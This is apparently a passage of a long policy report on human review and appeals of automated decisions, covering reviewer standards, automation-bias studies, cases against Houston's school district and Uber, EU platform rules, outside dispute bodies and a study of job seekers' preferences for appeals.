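A law that requires human review has to define it so that just clicking "confirm" doesn't count. The definition in Colorado's act and California's test of human involvement use similar words for different purposes. The table compares them, using the law firm Kegler Brown's summary of California's test.

| | Colorado: human review after an adverse decision | California: human involvement in the original decision |
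|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Can make or change the decision |
| Evidence | Considers relevant, available primary evidence | Analyses the output and any other relevant information |
| Competence | Has training in reviewing, and enough information about the system's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
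| Deference | Does not default to the system's output | No separate condition |
| Effect of passing the test | The deployer has provided a proper review | The rules on automated decisions do not apply |

A business that meets California's test for human involvement in the initial decision owes no appeal under these rules, so it has a reason to describe its staff as fully involved. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* explains that when a business does offer an appeal, the reviewer needs qualifications similar to those the test requires of staff.

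Colorado's condition that the reviewer must not "default" to the output does the most to prevent rubber-stamping, but it is hard to enforce because a reviewer's agreement with the software doesn't show whether they thought carefully or barely looked. The August draft treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review. That is reasonable evidence in a single case, but a reviewer who confirms a correct refusal has done the job equally well.

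A deployer could test its reviewers by slipping in cases it knows the system got wrong and counting how many they catch. Airports similarly test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

The August draft also required the reviewer, where feasible, to be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. It also barred managers from steering the result or punishing the reviewer for it. In October, Crenshaw objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the revised rule was still more prescriptive than the act, which he said required only a trained reviewer with the authority to override. The act does not mention independence, but Crenshaw left out its conditions on evidence, information and deference, which stop a trained reviewer with full authority from simply copying the score.

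### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it with a flight simulation in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Participants with an automated aid responded to 59% of the events that the aid failed to report. Participants without the aid responded to 97% of those events, although both groups' instruments showed the same information.

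Expertise makes reviewers less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced group graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

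Training may not stop reviewers from accepting an AI system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half could consult language model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. That half scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. A law that requires a trained reviewer, as Colorado's does, therefore still needs its other conditions.

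People also adopt the system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates to interview. Participants working alone or with a neutral system chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they favoured candidates of that race up to 90% of the time.

All of these participants were making a first decision. An appeal reviewer knows that the appellant disputes the decision and may have new evidence, so they may be more alert. But they also know the organisation has already committed to an answer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found that people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. Reviewers may therefore defer to a colleague's decision as readily as to a machine's.

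Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019) reports that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed that the process was objective. These reasons suggest that staff were not really checking the categories, although a low rate of changes can also mean that a system is accurate.

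In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and shift blame to front-line staff. He would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that any proposed oversight works. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a similar mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. The name refers to old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

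Green's argument is stronger against routine approval of every decision than against appeals. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task. An appeal that brings in facts the software never had gives the reviewer that kind of advantage.

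A study of American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial supports this explanation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information that the algorithm lacked.

### Hiding the score, allowing time and separating the reviewer

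Of these three features, the order in which the reviewer sees the case and the AI's assessment has the most direct experimental support. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), participants reached verdicts in legal cases based on testimony. When the AI's assessment was wrong, participants who judged the case before seeing it were more accurate than those who saw it first. When the assessment was right, seeing it first seemed to help in one experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in a second, larger one.

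Judging first can also make reviewers resist the AI when it is right. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was correct. This drawback is probably acceptable on appeal, because the system's output has already shaped the original decision and the purpose of the review is to find the system's mistakes.

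Hiding the score altogether would conflict with California's requirement that the reviewer analyse it. A deployer can meet that requirement and still get an independent judgement by having the reviewer examine the evidence and record a provisional decision before seeing the score. The loan reviewer would read the bank statement before learning that the software had scored the applicant at 5. If the provisional decision differed from the one the score supported, the reviewer would have to explain why.

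Fingerprint examination provides good evidence for separating the reviewer from the original decision-maker. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (Ulery et al., 2011), 169 examiners compared fingerprints. Checking the answers of examiners who had independently looked at the same prints against each other exposed every false match and most of the missed matches. The second examiners did not know the first answer, so the result supports using a separate reviewer who is not told the original decision. It does not show that moving the review to another department would help if the reviewer could see that decision.

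Giving reviewers more time also helps, up to a point. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues found that people were less anchored to a wrong AI prediction when they had longer to decide. Some organisations allow almost no time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system was a simple way to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a record of how long each review took, as Colorado's draft required, can show which reviews were too short to be real.

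Extra paperwork can undo these gains. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. If a lender makes reviewers write a page to overturn a refusal but only tick a box to confirm it, the reviewers will probably confirm too many refusals. Colorado's draft avoided this imbalance by requiring a written justification for either result.

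### A second AI system as the reviewer

Using software to review decisions would remove some of these problems. It can read a long file in seconds, at any hour, and doesn't get tired or fear a manager. A deployer could also afford to have it check every refusal, which would answer the main objection to reviewing only the decisions that people appeal. Two people who sent the same evidence would be more likely to get the same answer than if different members of staff had read it.

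A second AI system reviewing a decision may repeat the first one's mistake, a possibility that Lyons and colleagues raised in 2019. The most obvious cause is that both systems read the same file. If the file wrongly says that a loan applicant missed a payment, both will refuse her, however different their models are. Giving the second system her bank statement solves that problem, but models can also make the same errors of judgement. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

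Having a second AI system review a decision is a weaker safeguard if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose one system wrongly refuses 500 people and a second wrongly refuses 10% of qualified applicants. The second would repeat about 50 of the first system's mistakes if their errors were unrelated, but it might repeat most of them if both had learned from the same past decisions. A deployer can find out only by testing the second system on cases that the first is known to have got wrong, because the second system's overall accuracy doesn't show how many of those mistakes it would repeat.

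European law limits how far deployers can rely on automated review. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to have qualified staff supervise the handling of internal complaints about content and accounts. Staff can use software to help them, but platforms can't handle these complaints solely by automated means.

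Colorado's August draft was stricter in saying that automated decision-making technology "may not assist" in a human review, but the act's definition of that technology excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or draft material for human review. The draft would probably still have allowed a reviewer to read an AI summary of the tenant's file. If the summary left out the investigation that cleared the tenant, the reviewer would have repeated the original mistake even without seeing a score.

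Some public bodies and arbitration services have kept a person in charge while using software for much of the work of deciding cases. Gizmodo reported in September 2024 that Nevada planned to use a Google system to analyse hearings in appeals over unemployment benefits and draft rulings for human referees to check. Officials hoped this would cut about three hours of work to as little as five minutes in some cases. A legal-aid lawyer replied that the process could be that fast only if the referees' checks were cursory. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews and signs the award.

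Experiments on automation bias suggest the lawyer was right to worry, because a referee who starts from a finished draft sees the machine's answer first. It would be safer to let software grant straightforward appeals and send the rest to a person without a recommendation. Software could then approve the loan applicant within minutes based on her bank statement, but only a human reviewer could refuse her a second time.

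## Review outside the organisation and collective grievances

In an internal appeal, the organisation judges its own decision. Even a reviewer on a different team may have the same employer as the original decision-maker, and admitting a fault can be expensive if thousands of other people received the same decision. The person who appeals sees only their own case, while a union that hears from many workers may notice a problem they share.

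People can instead go to an arbitrator, a court, a regulator or a private dispute body, often with support from a union or campaign group.

### Union grievance procedures

In an American workplace with a union contract, a grievance usually begins with a meeting between the worker, the supervisor and a union steward, a colleague who represents members. If they cannot settle it, the union puts the complaint in writing and takes it to a department head, then to senior managers, with a deadline at each step. If the two sides still disagree, the union can ask for arbitration. The employer and the union jointly choose an arbitrator, who hears the evidence and can order the employer to reinstate a worker with back pay. The contract normally makes the arbitrator's decision binding, and courts seldom reconsider its merits.

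In dismissal cases, the employer usually has to prove that it had just cause. This helps workers whom software has scored poorly, because they don't have to disprove the score. A contract can also restrict in advance how the employer uses software. The Teamsters union's national contract with the delivery company UPS, for example, bars the company from dismissing a driver solely on information from GPS tracking, except for dishonesty.

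A union can bring a grievance about a practice, such as scheduling software that keeps changing people's shifts, on behalf of everyone it affects. But the union, not the worker, normally decides whether a case goes to arbitration, and it may drop one that looks weak or expensive. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Rejected job applicants generally cannot use the grievance procedure, because the contract covers current employees.

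### The Houston teachers' secret scores

Texas doesn't allow teachers' unions to bargain collectively, so Houston's teachers had no union contract under which they could take a dispute to binding arbitration. In 2014, their union and nine teachers sued the school district, which had begun ending teachers' contracts because of scores from a secret algorithm.

The software, EVAAS, came from the company SAS. It compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the school district set a goal in 2012 of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The school district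 also added low scores to its official reasons for not renewing a contract.

Teachers facing dismissal already had a right to a hearing, where they could bring a representative, present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, but none of this helped them check their scores. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which did not audit the results. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher did and still could not reproduce the scores. If the district found a mistake in one teacher's score, it would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay to reanalyse the whole district and other teachers' scores might change. A teacher could therefore be sure of her own score only by checking the data behind every teacher's score.

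The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars a public body from taking away someone's property without due process of law, and most of the teachers had a property right in their jobs. Earlier rulings required a school district to explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. The judge also relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the tests repeated, because nobody had kept the urine samples. The appeal court had ruled that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a chance to test the samples. The judge thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug tests are routine and widely accepted, whereas academics disagreed about whether scores like these measured good teaching.

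The district replied that the teachers could not force SAS to give up its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but concluded that the district should therefore stop using the scores for such serious decisions. This is a better answer to the trade-secret problem than Colorado's, which lets the deployer withhold the information and keep using the system.

The May 2017 ruling allowed only the due-process claim to go to trial. The judge rejected the other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The teachers therefore had a right to check that the district had calculated their scores correctly, but not to insist that the scores measure teaching well. Under the settlement that followed, which the union describes in AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to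 use the scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to consult teachers on how it appraises them and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

The Fourteenth Amendment does not bind private companies, so a warehouse worker with a secret productivity score could not bring the same claim.

### Drivers against Uber and Ola

European data protection law binds private companies, and ride-hailing drivers have used it to challenge Uber and its rival Ola. The App Drivers and Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, supported drivers who sued in Amsterdam.

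Drivers who challenged Uber in the Dutch courts had mixed results at first. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's statement that its staff had reviewed the decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, because the drivers had not contested it and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021). In another case that April, the court ordered Uber to reinstate several drivers, but by default, because Uber had not defended the claim.

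The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was more sceptical of Uber's account when it decided three linked cases in April 2023. One concerned four drivers whom Uber had permanently removed for alleged fraud. Uber said its software had flagged them using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team had then made the decision. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber had not shown how these employees influenced the result for three of the drivers, and saw no sign that anyone had asked these drivers for their side. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) reports that the court called the human review little more than "a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

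A company that wants to show that its staff made a decision therefore has good reason to speak to the person affected first, because it is much easier to prove that an interview took place than that an employee thought carefully about a score.

The court ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors had counted against them and, in general terms, how much weight each carried. In the linked cases, drivers also won access to much of the information they had requested about how Uber and Ola matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud scores. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the judgments, explains that the companies could not use trade secrets to justify withholding everything, because they could protect those secrets by disclosing only part of the information. But Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation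 to decisions made entirely by software. A driver whose case an employee had properly considered would have no such right, even if an algorithm had the most influence on the result.

Uber still did not give two of the drivers the explanation, so they had to go back to court to enforce the binding order they had won. In October 2023 the district court ruled that Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. According to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, Uber had sent more details only about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed.

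### The 2026 fine on Uber

A regulator can investigate a whole practice and has powers that drivers don't. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of Uber drivers, who eventually numbered 171. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000.

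The Uber case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, permanently if the ratings stayed low. Sterling reports for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects and had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. It also found that Uber had since stopped both violations.

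Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Uber said in a statement, reported in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), that the authority had examined policies the company dropped years ago, and that drivers now get human reviews and can appeal. It also told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

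That number is a weak defence because it covers a single year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. Even a brief suspension can cost a driver the week's rent. But the authority has not published a total either, so outsiders cannot judge how many people the practice harmed.

The drivers will receive none of the fine, which goes to the state. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. The fine may also be reduced or annulled. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* cites an analysis showing that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR has been annulled by courts or is still being challenged by companies. Uber is still contesting two earlier fines that arose from the same French complaint.

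### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 should soon reduce how often drivers and couriers have to sue to get an answer about a decision. Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker, or a representative acting for them, can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks or, if it cannot, offer compensation. It must also take steps to avoid repeating the mistake, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

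These rights extend to self-employed people, which matters because courts often disagree about whether a driver is an employee, and collective agreements usually cover only employees. The Dutch union FNV argued that the taxi industry's collective agreement should cover Uber drivers, but in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to treat all of them as employees, as Eurofound's *Uber ruling* records.

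A single worker cannot see patterns in a platform's decisions, so the directive also requires platforms to give workers' representatives detailed information about their automated systems and to involve them in regular checks of the systems' effects. The representatives can bring in an expert, whom larger platforms must pay. But platforms still review their own decisions, so a courier who disagrees with the answer has to go to court or find a regulator willing to act.

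Most couriers cannot yet rely on any of this. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries tagged in the Hungarian report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about half of the others were debating legislation on the eve of the deadline, and that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. A directive does not normally bind a private company until a country has turned it into national law, so a courier in France or Hungary has to use the GDPR until then.

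### Deactivation appeals in American states

Washington State goes further than the EU in one respect, because it gives ride-hailing drivers a review that the company does not control. Under a 2022 law, drivers whose accounts are deactivated can get help from a driver resource centre funded by a small charge on each trip. The company must explain its decision and try to settle the dispute informally. If that fails, a panel that includes a neutral member acceptable to both sides decides whether the company had just cause. The panel's decision is binding, and it can award back pay. This closely resembles union arbitration, although the drivers are not employees. Minnesota and Colorado passed laws in 2024 that also let drivers challenge a deactivation, but there the company itself reconsiders the decision.

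Back pay requires an estimate of what the driver would have earned. If someone averaged $900 a week before a wrongful five-week deactivation, a simple estimate is $4,500. Real earnings records are messier. They contain hundreds of trips, tips and bonuses, which union staff used to enter by hand. *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates this calculation. The researchers developed it over six months with Washington's largest union of ride-hailing drivers, then deployed it for a three-month trial, during which 178 people signed up. The tool cut calculation time by more than 95% and produced reports that lawyers could use in arbitration.

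The number of sign-ups does not show how many people recovered money, and some drivers were wary of sharing their earnings data. FareShare also cannot help prove that a deactivation was wrong. But a union with limited staff can take on more cases if each needs less paperwork, and a company has more reason to settle when it can see what delay is costing it.

### Disputes with online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms two levels of review, except on platforms run by small companies. If Instagram closes a shop's account because software mistook its photographs for adverts for counterfeit goods, Article 20 gives the owner at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported content that the platform left online can also complain.

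Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users affected by a platform's moderation decision, including people who reported content, can take the dispute to an independent body of their choice that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a complicated case. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision. Users can also go to court before, during or after the process.

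Far more disputes end within the platforms' own complaint systems than reach the certified bodies. According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through these internal systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed roughly 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the certified bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

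One of the busiest bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin. Its first transparency report, published in 2025, counted nearly 10,000 disputes, about a third of them within its remit, and more than 1,500 decisions. Over three-quarters of the decisions went against the platform. But the centre decides for the user by default if the platform does not send it the disputed content, so many of these decisions reflect poor cooperation more than poor moderation. Platforms must report each year what share of the bodies' decisions they carried out, which at least makes it possible to see which platforms ignore the process.

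Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, already had its own outside reviewer, the Oversight Board, which issued its first decisions in January 2021. Its members include lawyers, academics and journalists. Users can appeal to the board after exhausting Meta's internal appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. Unlike the European bodies, the board can make binding decisions, so Meta must restore or remove the disputed post as the board decides unless doing so would break the law. Meta only has to respond to the board's wider policy recommendations, although the board reports that Meta has carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of them.

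The board chooses which cases to hear. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued 53 decisions, or about one for every 7,500 appeals. It works more like a constitutional court than an appeals service, because it decides few individual cases but can use a single post to question a rule that affects millions of people.

### Delay, cost and independence

Outside review solves some of the problems of internal appeals and adds others. The table compares the main routes.

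| Route | Who can start it | Who decides | Who pays | What binds the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union grievance | A worker or the union; usually only the union can go to arbitration | An arbitrator chosen by both sides | Usually both sides equally | The arbitrator's decision |
| Due-process lawsuit, as in Houston | Affected public employees or their union | A judge | The parties | A court order or settlement |
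| GDPR lawsuit, as against Uber and Ola | The person affected, often with a group's support | A judge | The parties | A court order, sometimes with daily penalties |
| GDPR complaint | The person affected, or a non-profit group acting for them | A data protection authority | The public | An order or fine, subject to appeal |
| Platform Work Directive | The worker or a representative | The platform | The platform | A duty to reply within two weeks and correct violations, once in national law |
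| Washington deactivation appeal | The driver, with help from the resource centre | A panel with a neutral member | A charge on trips supports the driver's side | The panel's decision, including back pay |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | The user, or someone who reported content | A certified body that the user chooses | Mostly the platform | Only a duty to cooperate |
| Oversight Board | The user or Meta | The board | A trust that Meta funds | The decision on the post, but not policy advice |

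Delay is the most serious objection to outside review when someone's income is at stake. Six years passed between the French complaint and the fine on Uber. The Houston teachers waited three years for a ruling, by which time the district had dropped its contract with SAS. Even the 90 days allowed under the Digital Services Act are a long time for a shop that sells mainly through Instagram. Back pay makes waiting less harmful, but only for people who can borrow enough to get by until they win. A deployer could prevent more of the harm by keeping the account open during the review unless there is an immediate danger, such as when a driver is accused of assault.

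Lawsuits are also too expensive for most individual disputes. Houston's school district paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs, which is more than most dismissed workers could risk and far out of proportion to a dispute over one removed post. The expense was reasonable for a union because one case could protect all of its more than 6,100 members. The strongest argument for collective action is therefore partly financial, since a group can afford to prove a fault that harms each person too little to pursue alone.

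Non-binding decisions are easier to defend for small disputes. A platform will probably accept a fast, cheap process more readily if it can reject the occasional bad result, and the user can still sue. Non-binding decisions are a poor substitute for arbitration when someone has lost a job, because the company can ignore them even when the stakes are this high.

Many of these bodies are funded by the companies they judge. Appeals Centre Europe started with a €15 million grant from the Oversight Board's trust, which Meta had funded, and now charges platforms a fee for each case. Users pay €5, refunded if they win. Being paid per case may give a body more reason to favour users than the platforms that fund it, because users choose the body and one that never found for them would soon run out of cases. Labour arbitrators have to satisfy both sides to keep getting work, which is a better safeguard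 than depending on either side alone.

The Oversight Board depends on Meta for future funding, although Meta cannot take back the money it has already put into the trust. The board overturned Meta's original decisions on individual posts in about 90% of the cases it decided in 2023, but it has less influence over the company's larger decisions. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025, the board could only complain afterwards that the company had acted hastily and departed from its usual procedure.

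## Whether appeals keep people engaged

An organisation may offer appeals that no law or union contract requires, hoping that people who can complain will stay. A delivery app that suspends good couriers by mistake loses less if they contest the suspension than if they sign up with a rival.

Engagement here means observable behaviour: people keep applying, working or buying, supply the information an organisation asks for, comply with decisions that go against them, and complain when something is wrong instead of leaving. These behaviours don't always go together. A customer who accepts a refusal politely may never come back. A courier may keep working for an app they despise because they have rent to pay. Much of the research on appeals measures other things, such as how fair people think a process is, so it is only indirect evidence of what they would do.

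### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but often not what. A complaint contains more information, but complaining takes effort, and people do it only if they think it might work. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, keeps people from leaving at once, which makes them more likely to complain first.

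Hirschman's starting example was Nigeria's railways, whose service stayed poor despite competition from lorries because public money covered their losses and the customers who would have complained most had already switched. Employers that use hiring software can lose their best critics in the same way. The applicants who could most easily prove that their rejection was wrong are often strong candidates with other offers, so they have little reason to appeal.

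*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) uses Hirschman's terms to describe an appeal as a form of voice and opting out of an automated process as a form of exit. Someone who opts out avoids the software but remains a candidate with the same employer, which is a milder step than applying elsewhere.

Staying with an organisation is better evidence of approval when people can leave, and some cannot. Australians who received a robodebt demand had no other government to turn to, so their continuing to deal with the welfare agency does not show that they accepted its decisions.

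### Two accounts of why the process matters

One explanation is that people value an appeal because it gives them some control over the result and might correct a mistake. Another is that they value it because a hearing shows that the organisation takes them seriously. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a very accurate system, where an appeal would rarely correct anything but could still show respect.

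Complaints about automated decisions often concern respect. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on decisions made by algorithms. Participants objected that such decisions were arbitrary, judged individuals by generalisations and offended people's dignity. The last two objections could apply even to a correct decision.

The classic test of the two accounts is Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, in which 179 students worked on a task for which an experimenter set a goal. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, when it was too late to influence the goal, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. The students' sense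 of control explained only part of the benefit of having a say.

Research on employees gave a different result. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* reports a survey of 157 production workers about how their organisation set budgets. Having a say made the process seem fairer because it gave the workers control, and the survey did not confirm any separate benefit from expressing their views. Workers who thought the process fairer were also more committed to the organisation. A survey is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment. But the workers had to live with the budgets, whereas the students could forget the goal when they went home, and people with more at stake may care more about whether speaking up works.

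The option to appeal may also affect people who never use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 students, the opportunity to speak made a process seem fairer, but actually speaking did not. A deployer that receives few appeals therefore can't conclude that nobody values the option.

### What job seekers chose

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested the two accounts on AI hiring systems with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. The random variation lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. They recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States, three-quarters of whom said an AI system had evaluated them before. Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose from each pair the one they would rather be judged by.

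The systems differed in six ways. The AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided, or made suggestions to a human who decided. It wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The employer either offered or did not offer each of the other four features: a meaningful explanation, a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out), a human re-review after a rejection (the appeal), and an independent audit for bias.

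The table shows how much each change raised the probability that a job seeker would choose a system. For example, job seekers chose systems with an appeal 57.9% of the time, compared with 42.3% for systems without one.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human decides, with AI screening or suggestions, instead of AI alone | 0.272 |
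| Appeal | 0.156 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

Applicants valued putting a human in charge about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections in the worst system. They cared least about the audit. The researchers had predicted this because an audit gives a rejected applicant nothing to use. But audits can catch bad rules that appeals miss, so applicants' preferences are a poor guide to which safeguards protect them.

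People valued an appeal about equally whether wrongful rejections were at 10% or 30%. If they valued it for correcting errors, it should have been worth more at the higher rate. The difference in value was only 0.001 (90% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.022), and the researchers had decided in advance to treat any change smaller than 0.05 as negligible. The values of the opt-out, the explanation and the audit also changed by less than 0.05.

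A rough calculation shows that error correction alone poorly explains how much applicants valued appeals. They valued a cut of 20 percentage points in wrongful rejections at 0.285, or about 0.014 per point. An appeal that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would remove 5 points of error from the best system and 15 from the worst, so it should have been worth about 0.07 in the best system and 0.21 in the worst. Applicants valued it at about 0.15 in both. Even an appeal that reversed every wrongful rejection in the best system would have been worth only about 0.14, assuming that the last few errors matter as much as the others.

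Applicants also preferred AI suggestions to AI screening by 0.030, whatever the error rate. A human sees the applications that the AI would reject only when the AI makes suggestions. If applicants were thinking mainly about correcting mistakes, this preference too should have grown with the error rate.

### Other explanations for the result

The experiment does not prove that applicants wanted respect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect appeals to work less well at an employer whose system makes many mistakes. If an appeal caught half the errors in the best system but only a sixth of those in the worst, it would remove 5 percentage points of error from each, so its value would be the same for both. Applicants may also suspect that an employer offers an appeal because its system is worse than it admits.

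Another explanation is self-interest. An applicant who is unsure of being qualified may value an appeal as a second chance at the job, even if the system rarely rejects qualified people. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. In its online study, the preference was stronger among people who generally want more control over their lives.

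The value of human involvement was about the same at 10% and 20% wrongful rejections, then fell from 0.289 to 0.239 at 30%. The error-correction account predicts that it would rise with the error rate. The researchers do not read much into the fall because it was not statistically significant in a different type of model.

They also expected appeals and opt-outs to be worth more when a human already took part in the decision, since a person can act on what an applicant says. The value of an appeal rose by 0.025, though again in only one of the two models, and the value of the opt-out did not rise. These results give little sign that a human decision-maker makes an appeal unnecessary. An employer that puts a recruiter in charge and abolishes the appeal would take away something applicants want.

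The study's biggest limitation is that participants compared descriptions of systems instead of applying for a job. They could not reject both systems, whereas a real applicant can apply elsewhere or decide that any job is better than none. They came from an online panel that does not represent all job seekers. They also did not have to spend time on an appeal or risk losing it, as real applicants would.

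Other answers from the participants suggest that approval and behaviour can differ. On a five-point scale, their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief that such employers have a right to decide this way averaged 2.85. About 8% rejected that right and still intended to apply. An employer with plenty of applicants therefore cannot assume that those applicants accept its use of AI.

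### What borrowers think is fair

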